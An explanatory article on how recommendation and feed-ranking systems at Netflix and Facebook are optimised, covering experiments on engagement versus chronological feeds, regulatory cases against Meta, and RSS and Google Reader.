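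In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Netflix engineers Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention their "north star" but say that optimising for it alone is impractical. Instead, they train the recommender on a *proxy reward*, a score computed from what a member does with a recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. Some of these actions come weeks later or never, so another model predicts them. But they often found that a model that predicted behaviour more accurately in historical data made no difference or did worse in a live test.

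### Recent experiments and the advertising tier

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about satisfaction from an early 2025 experiment on 8.6 million subscribers. For 60 days, one group kept an unchanged recommender while the other received every update that Netflix released. The updates increased viewing by 0.37% and the number of different titles played by 1.2%. They also shifted recommendations from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. The researchers argue that a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data to match people with anything else, and that better algorithms need less data.

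Members with the updated recommender gave 0.57% more positive thumbs, but to a slightly smaller share of their plays. They were also slightly less likely to watch at least 30 minutes of a title, or all of a shorter one. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, suggest that better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped. On this evidence, members found more titles they liked, but the average title they played was about as good as before or marginally worse.

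Netflix has also been combining its many specialised systems. *One model to rule recommendations* (Feng, 2025) describes how the company learns from viewing histories centrally and reuses the results across its rankers. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) writes out a member's history as text and has a large language model score the catalogue. In training, each past action has a weight, similar to the confidence that Hu and colleagues gave each viewing record. The weights depend partly on whether similar actions tended to bring members back or led them to explore more of the catalogue. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, GenRec improved the company's core metric by 0.006%. It used about one-fortieth as many labelled examples as the existing ranker.

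Other weights in GenRec's training serve "business objectives", such as balancing exposure between films, games, live events and podcasts, so these objectives can influence recommendations alongside members' tastes. In 2013, Amatriain had written that Netflix recommended a title because it matched what the company knew of the member's tastes, not because it suited the business.

The cheaper tier with advertising, which Netflix introduced in 2022, changes the incentives more directly. AI CERTs reports that in May 2025 Netflix announced 94 million monthly users of the tier, and Netflix's *Proxy Statement and Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* lists the growth of advertising among the reasons for its record results in 2024. Li and colleagues do not include advertising revenue among the rewards they describe, but the recommender still learns from plays and viewing time, and more viewing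 on the advertising tier creates more room for adverts. An update that lengthens viewing on that tier can now bring in revenue even if it makes nobody more likely to keep their subscription.

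## Facebook: from EdgeRank to meaningful social interactions

Unlike Netflix, which buys or commissions the films it recommends, Facebook ranks posts by users, publishers and political parties, who can change what they post once they learn what the ranking rewards. Facebook also earns nearly all its money from advertising. Many of its ranking weights are public because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed a large set of internal documents in 2021.

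Facebook launched News Feed in 2006. Until then the site had been a collection of separate profiles, and the feed brought friends' updates together in one list. Many users were outraged, and some called the product manager, Ruchi Sanghvi, the devil. According to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016), the company introduced an algorithm in 2009 to order the updates.

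### EdgeRank

Facebook explained this algorithm, EdgeRank, at its F8 conference in 2010. It called each item in the feed an "object" and each interaction with an item, such as a comment, like or tag, an "edge". An item's score for a particular viewer was a sum over its edges:

score = Σ *u* × *w* × *d*

Here *u* is the viewer's affinity for the person who made the edge, *w* is the weight of that type of edge, and *d* is a time-decay factor that shrinks as the edge gets older. MarketingSherpa's *Social Media Marketing* explains that affinity grew when the viewer messaged someone, looked at their profile or commented on their photos. Affinity was therefore a form of implicit feedback. Facebook did not publish the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented.

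| Post | Interactions | Affinity | Weight | Time decay | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | Sister's comment, yesterday | 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| Wedding photo | Cousin's like, yesterday | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Joke | Acquaintance's comment, today | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Joke | Ten acquaintances' likes, today | 0.1 each | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The wedding photo scores 2.05 and the joke 1.40, so two interactions from close relatives outrank eleven newer ones from acquaintances. Seven more likes from acquaintances today would put the joke ahead. In explaining why users' friends never saw some of their updates, The Next Web (2011) pointed out that Facebook's business depended on clicks and that people click on photos more readily than on text.

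### Predicting what each reader will do

By 2013, Facebook had not used the name EdgeRank internally for about two and a half years. It had moved to machine learning, and Lars Backstrom, who managed the ranking engineers, estimated that the model had as many as 100,000 weights. Its inputs still included affinity, edge weight and time decay, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*.

EdgeRank added up interactions that had already happened. The newer kind of ranking estimates what a particular reader will do on seeing a post. For each possible action *a*, such as liking, commenting or resharing, a model predicts a probability *P*(*a*). The system multiplies each probability by a number of points, *v*(*a*), and adds up the results:

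score = Σ *v*(*a*) × *P*(*a*)

The software learns the thousands of weights inside the prediction model from past behaviour. The points, however, express how much the company wants each action to happen, which data about readers cannot determine. If a comment is worth 30 points and a like 1, a 1% chance of a comment counts as much as a 30% chance of a like.

### The 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts that led to "meaningful interactions" between people. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) gave the example of a friend asking for advice, and said the feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected the time people spent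 on Facebook to fall.

The company was also worried about falling engagement, though it publicised this reason less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article drawing on the internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Personal posts had been declining for years, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. An internal training video cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and a commercial concern that people would leave an app that was bad for them. As with YouTube's switch to watch time, the company could sincerely believe that the change was good for both users and itself.

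Facebook called the new metric *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI, and its staff had little more than a month to decide how many points to give each action. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, as Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result.

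So the points partly measured how well an action encouraged the author to post again, which isn't the same as whether the reader was glad to have seen the post. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noticed that the document never mentioned asking users about the content of posts.

These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as love, haha or angry) | 5 |
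| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook gave some event replies 30 points. A comment counted as "significant" if it had at least five different words or similar units of text, and a message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people involved were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Whether a comment was "significant" did not depend on what it said, so a five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word congratulation.

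### How an argument outranks a photo

Suppose Facebook has to order two posts for one reader: a friend's holiday photo and an angry political post shared by another friend. The probabilities in this example are invented, and it assumes that interactions between friends get full points.

| Action | Points | Chance for photo | Chance for political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 4% (love) | 6% (angry) |
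| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 2% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 3% |

If every action were worth one point, the photo would score 0.35 and the political post 0.16. With Facebook's points, the photo scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.80, and the political post scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.35. The reader therefore sees the political post first, despite being six times as likely to like the photo.

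The angry emoji attracted most of the attention when the documents came out. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as five likes since 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook's reasoning was that a reaction showed a post had made a greater emotional impression than a like did. All reactions still had equal weight in December 2019, but by September 2020 the angry reaction was down to 1.5 points, and Facebook planned to reduce it to zero around 1 October. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

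In the example, cutting the angry reaction to 1.5 points lowers the political post's score to 1.14, and cutting it to zero lowers it to 1.05. The post still ranks above the photo because two-thirds of its original score came from comments. The adjustment for closeness makes more difference. If the reader would be arguing with strangers, the political post's original score of 1.35 falls to 0.41 and the photo ranks first. The political post has its advantage when the people sharing it and arguing about it are friends. Facebook's real ranking used many other factors, including a penalty for posts that openly begged for comments, so the example illustrates the incentive but doesn't reproduce anyone's actual feed.

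### What followed

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly succeeded. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the decline in comments and, in most cases, increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But according to a November 2019 research note that Metz describes, MSI increased revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both could be true if people spent more time on the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, but the published accounts don't explain the difference. The evidence suggests that the sacrifice Zuckerberg had described was small at most.

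According to one internal memo, people considered posts from close connections more meaningful, which was the stated purpose of the change. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that nearly all white people supposedly say. Facebook users had shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own researchers found in November that links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. They looked at 13 other publishers and websites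 and found that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties made similar complaints. In an April 2019 report, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had increased its share of negative posts from half to 80%, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Several parties said they worried about the long-term effects on democracy, though some had become much more negative themselves.

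The documents are good evidence of Facebook's point values, its commercial motives and its staff's warnings, but weaker evidence that the ranking made politics nastier. The parties were describing their own conduct and had a strong incentive to blame Facebook for it, and the published accounts describe no comparison with similar parties less exposed to the change. One outside firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but it measured the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan separatism, which would have made people angrier under any algorithm. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. That is surely right, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded divisive posts.

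Facebook's tests of one component, "downstream MSI", provide better evidence of cause and effect. The component raised a post's position if the system predicted that the post would attract comments and shares as it passed from one resharer to the next. It could promote a post to someone because of the predicted reactions of people further along the chain. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

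Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company had been more flexible when MSI hurt its business. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was mixing MSI with more recommended video in 11 countries. Facebook did not announce until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

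Backstrom, by then a vice-president, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that Facebook had a team to limit the harm. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. She also said Facebook had run three separate tests before launch. Both replies are compatible with the documents. Gizmodo, which later published many of the ranking documents, called them an unfiltered but fragmented record, so outsiders may still not know about some tests and decisions.

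### From friends to strangers

MSI was supposed to bring friends back into the feed, and for a while their posts did make up most of it. In August 2021, Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) put posts from friends and family at 57% of what people saw. Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta later that year, and Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) put the share from friends in the United States at 20.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Recommended posts from accounts, groups and pages the user had no connection with made up 36.6%, down from 39.0% the previous quarter. The two friend figures are not strictly comparable, because Meta used to count friends together with other people a user followed. But adding every post that people saw as followers of a public account raises the 2026 figure only to 35.0%.

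These figures leave out advertisements and anything people watch outside the main feed. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case that Meta won, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spent only 17% of all their time on Facebook viewing friends' content. On Instagram, which Meta also owns, the share was 7%. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, which Zuckerberg had wanted to reduce in 2018.

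The court attributed the change partly to smartphones and faster mobile data, which let people watch video anywhere and keep up with friends in group chats. It did not accept that Meta's products had become worse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the judge saw the move towards strangers' videos as a response to consumer preferences. That may well be right about what people choose to watch, but those choices may not reflect what they value, since a documentary fan on Netflix could also choose silly films night after night.

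Meta benefits when people watch more. Its finance chief said ranking improvements in late 2025 had increased views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7%, and MarketBeat reports that these improvements had the largest quarterly effect on revenue of any Facebook product launches in two years. In the first quarter of 2026, time spent watching video on Facebook grew by more than 8% worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*.

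### Whose choices a feed reflects

Courts have begun to consider how far a company is responsible for what its algorithms select. In August 2026 a Californian judge declined to block a state law restricting personalised feeds for children. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge held such feeds to be a "mirror" of users' own interests, not protected speech. The comparison fits a ranking's predictions of what users will do better than it fits the points the company assigns to each kind of interaction. Facebook's users had much the same interests before and after January 2018, but their feeds changed because the company decided a comment was worth thirty likes.

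The following month, a Frankfurt court put more emphasis on the company's role and held Meta liable for fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stan, 2026). European law can protect a company from liability for other people's material that it merely hosts, but the court ruled that Meta's algorithms put it outside that protection. The case concerned advertisements, so it does not settle who is responsible for the order of ordinary posts.

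In July 2026 the European Commission accused Meta under the EU's Digital Services Act of making Facebook and Instagram addictive, and told it to turn off autoplay and infinite scrolling by default. The findings are preliminary and Meta can still contest them, but a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*.

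The same law gives people a right to a feed without profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what they want. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains how three of the law's articles fit together. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer such a feed, Article 27 requires them to let users control their recommendations, and Article 25 bans manipulative design. Meta offered a *chronological feed*, which shows posts from followed sources, newest first, but its apps returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved between sections.

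The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember a user's choice. Meta said the work would take at least six to twelve months, but it introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Roughly 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

Meta also appealed, but withdrew its main objections before the hearing. The finding that Meta had broken the law therefore stood, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not re-examine it in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, but rejected a complaint that the small arrow leading to Instagram's other feed was too hard to notice. It did not rule on Bits of Freedom's complaint that people who chose the unprofiled feed lost some of the app's functions, because Bits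 of Freedom had not attached a legal claim to it.

By August 2026 Meta appeared to be obeying all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), and had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. They also give users less freedom than GroupLens did, because Meta designs both feeds and users can't replace them with a ranking made by someone else. A chronological feed removes Meta's predictions from the order of posts, but it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Fabbri asks whether people will use the control they now have. An experiment during the 2020 American election had already tested what happens when researchers switch users to a chronological feed.

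## Experiments on whether engagement ranking serves users

A drop in the time people spend on a site after it gives them a chronological feed could mean that they liked the ranked feed better or that they found it harder to stop using. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a site in this position to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want a refill or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl away.

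### Two selves in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate self, which thinks about the visit as a whole. The user looks at one item after another, and for each one gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. While the deliberate self is interested, it gets an average value of *v* from each item. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing from further items.

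The user can't always leave at that point. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one without stopping to think. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average, the deliberate self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items, and the impulsive self then adds another *p*/(1 − *p*):

items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

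welfare per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Welfare here means the net benefit to the deliberate self, which decides whether to visit and stays away if it expects a loss. This example uses invented numbers, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
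| More moreish | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Making the content either more interesting or more moreish lengthens visits from five items to eight. Welfare rises to 8 with the more interesting content and falls to 2 with the more moreish content, but the company sees only that visits last eight items. If it keeps making the content more moreish, visits grow to ten items, at which point the user gains nothing from them. Beyond that the user stops visiting, so engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

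Some moreishness can be good for people, because a video that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also raised *v* from 2 to 2.4, welfare would increase from 5 to 6.

The company in this model wants its users to be as well off as possible, but it goes wrong because it sees only what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked a site on the user's behalf would have the same problem if it learned only from the user's activity. Users would therefore need a way to tell the agent what they want, in addition to owning it. The model assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones. Someone who thinks an idle hour of silly videos needs no justification would also count some of the impulsive self's enjoyment, which would make the losses in the table smaller.

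*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) applies a similar idea to which item a person picks, rather than how long they stay. It gives each item an "enrichment" value and a "temptation" value, and assumes that people choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose temptation gets 70% of the weight. A documentary with 9 for enrichment and 2 for temptation scores 4.1, a drama with 6 and 5 scores 5.3, and scrolling on a phone, with 1 and 6, scores 4.5. If a service recommends only the documentary, the person will scroll on their phone instead. Recommending the drama does them more good because they will watch it.

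The best recommendation therefore depends on what else the person might do, and for a student who should be revising, it may be nothing. To estimate the two values, Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, which would make ratings useful even though they predict viewing poorly. Their method did better than the alternatives in simulations and on a set of film ratings, but they did not test it on live users. They think it suits video services better than social feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

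### What people do and what they say they want

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run on Facebook and Instagram, with Meta's cooperation, during the 2020 American election. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group of consenting users had a chronological feed, while a control group kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

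*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for use of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers paid American users to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people differ, and it allows comparisons between outcomes on different scales. An effect of 0.2 SD would typically move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile.

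Both results favour engagement ranking if we assume that people do what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested that assumption in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

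Users preferred the engagement-ranked tweets by only 0.06 SD. They liked the political tweets that the ranking selected 0.18 SD less than those in the chronological set. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, behaviour conflicted with stated preference. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is not much like scrolling. People may be more high-minded in a survey than while scrolling, but the two-selves model describes this same difference between considered answers and habitual behaviour.

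Milli and colleagues then assembled a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan material than the engagement feed, and its tweets made readers feel happier. The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. A feed that gives people what they ask for may therefore be both more pleasant and more one-sided.

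This may partly be because there were only about twenty tweets for each person, roughly half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, also found that ranking by stated preferences was a promising complement to engagement ranking. Participants thought that platforms kept using engagement because it suited their business, not because it reflected what users valued.

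William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", showed less from people who post constantly, and was less likely to show toxic posts and more likely to show constructive ones.

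After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed, although the posts themselves received slightly lower enjoyment ratings, according to reading notes on the paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. If so, even asking people about individual posts, as YouTube's surveys do with videos, may not reveal how they feel about the service as a whole.

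These experiments do not show that engagement ranking makes people unhappy in general. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being. But a question about life satisfaction is an imprecise way to measure whether half an hour on X was worthwhile.

### Hostility and political attitudes

Engagement ranking showed people more hostile material on both Twitter and Bluesky. In Milli's study, engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more animosity towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) than chronological tweets did. Readers said these tweets made them feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). On Bluesky, the engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more posts expressing moral outrage before the election and nearly 80% more after it. It also made people think their networks were more hostile to the other party, but did not significantly change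 what they posted, liked or shared.

When Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram, they found no detectable effect on political attitudes, including *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. One might have expected an effect, because seeing more hostility could widen that gap.

A chronological feed is an imprecise test of the idea because it changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility and increased political content, and those changes could have offset each other. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) changed only users' exposure to hostile posts. A browser extension intercepted the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A large language model scored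 each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts far down some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's. Control groups kept their feeds unchanged.

Afterwards, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than their control group. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using X, but the difference had disappeared by the final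 survey.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that hiding the hostile posts did not significantly reduce users' time on X or their rates of liking and reposting. A larger experiment might find small losses, but the hostile posts attracted no more engagement than milder political posts did. X could probably show fewer of them without losing much engagement.

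In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes for longer. They analysed data from 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics.

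Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees, as people became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Reports of good experiences fell slightly, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the ranking that added news and another that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

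Stray's results help explain why research on feeds can look contradictory. The added news reduced polarization by 0.044 SD but made people's experiences worse by 0.068 SD, so whether it looks like a success depends on which outcome a study measures. Time, satisfaction, the hostility people see and the opinions they hold are separate outcomes, and there is no reason to expect them all to improve together. The alternatives also had a different principal from the feed that Milli assembled. Stray's team was trying to reduce conflict in society, which is reasonable but not necessarily what users would have asked for.

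The order in which people experience the feeds may also matter. About a quarter of participants in the X experiment had been using the chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could study switching the algorithm on separately from switching it off. Those who switched to the ranked feed became 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of views about policy and current events. About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change.

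Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though that part of the experiment was about three times as large. This may be because people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 28% more posts from those activists than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. If something similar happened on Facebook before 2020, turning off the ranking for three months could not reveal how much it had already influenced people.

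People who deliberately choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm from people who never changed the default. The contrast remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The direction of the effect also depended on what X promoted in 2023, so another platform could shift opinions the other way or not at all.

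### The 2020 emergency measures

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used during the study, which Meta changed partway through. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, which the original paper did not report, to limit false claims of voter fraud. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) raised the problem again this July and said the measures began in early November, about six weeks into the experiment.

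The criticism applies most directly to a finding favorable to Facebook, that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the 40.9%. One figure can't be subtracted from the other because Bagchi's team rated news outlets, while the original study classified posts by the record of whoever posted them.

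Courthouse News reported on the exchange that followed in the journal *Science*. Meta told the editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the study's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. The researchers responded in a letter to the journal. Their paper had already acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system. This caveat is fair, but readers would not have learned from it that the system changed during the study.

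The emergency measures probably don't explain why people with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms, but they make the lack of any effect on attitudes harder to interpret. For part of the experiment, Meta had deliberately made the control group's feed less inflammatory, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the effects of Facebook's everyday ranking.

### Longer periods and whole societies

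All these experiments changed only some people's feeds, so politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently, and even the chronological feeds consisted of posts by people used to competing for engagement. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and publishers would probably adapt, as European parties said they had after Facebook's 2018 change. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits. It could, but people might also learn to write posts that the software rates as constructive but that aren't.

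The experiments also lasted six months at most, while many people have used these platforms for years. Over a longer period, ranking influences whom people follow, as it did on X, and so changes the chronological feed that researchers use for comparison. A chronological feed can therefore show what happens when a platform stops ranking posts for a user today, but not what that user would be reading or thinking if the platform had never ranked posts for them.

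Researchers may struggle to run longer or larger tests. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms increasingly restrict collaboration and access to data, and that browser extensions require money, technical skill and willing participants. Stray's extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Brady's team could build its own rankings because Bluesky lets outsiders do so, as GroupLens did thirty years earlier.

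## Google Reader and the decline of RSS

RSS (Really Simple Syndication), which dates from 1999, lets people follow websites without a platform in between. Each website publishes a list of its newest items in a standard format, and a program on the user's side, called a *feed reader*, collects the lists from the sites the user has chosen. Google ran a popular one, Google Reader, from 2005 until 2013.

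### How a feed works

A site's list, or *feed*, is a text file at a fixed web address. Under the Berkman Center's *RSS 2.0 Specification* (2003), the file describes the site and then lists any number of items. An item usually has a title, a link, and either a summary or the full text. It can also have a "guid", a string of characters unique to that item.

Suppose a blog's feed lists posts 96 to 110, and the feed reader has already shown its user posts up to 107. The program downloads the file, compares the posts' guids with those it has stored, and marks 108, 109 and 110 as unread. It does the same for every other site on the user's list and checks them all again later. The blogger doesn't need to know who subscribes, and nobody needs an account with a third company.

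Most feed readers can export a user's subscriptions as an OPML file, which is essentially a list of feed addresses. Another reader can import the file, so people can change programs without finding all their sites again. The software company UserLand developed the format in 2000, according to the Library of Congress' *Outline Processor Markup Language (OPML) 2.0*.

Someone who runs a feed reader on their own computer is therefore its principal in every way relevant here. They hold the subscription list and the record of what they have read. The program's objective is to show what their chosen sites have published, normally newest first. Nobody can buy a place in the list of items, although a site can put advertisements in its own. If the program costs anything, the user pays for it.

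The user also has to do the filtering. Suppose a person follows 40 blogs that each post once a week and two news sites that each publish 100 stories a day. That comes to about 206 items a day, 97% of them from the news sites. At five seconds per headline, deciding what to read takes about 17 minutes a day. RSS itself has no way to move the best blog posts to the top or to suggest a blog the user has never heard of.

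Some people enjoyed choosing their feeds, including Bradley (2013), who wrote in *Cry the beloved Google Reader* of having "adored tending my own garden". Others felt guilty about what they hadn't read. In *Google Reader was building the wrong future*, Guay (2026) quotes a user who liked Google Reader but found that the posts waiting there "felt like neglected homework".

A feed reader that runs on a single computer can also miss items. Feeds tend to list only recent ones (an early version of RSS allowed no more than 15), so some can disappear from the feed while the program is off for a week. Google offered a free server that checked feeds all the time, so it caught these items and let users read them from any device.

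### The rise and closure of Google Reader

Reader began as a tool Google engineer Chris Wetherell wrote for checking feeds from Blogger, the company's blogging service. Guay writes that hundreds of thousands of people joined within a couple of weeks of its launch and it became the most popular feed reader. Reader had an option to sort items by relevance, though an early reviewer found that this didn't work.

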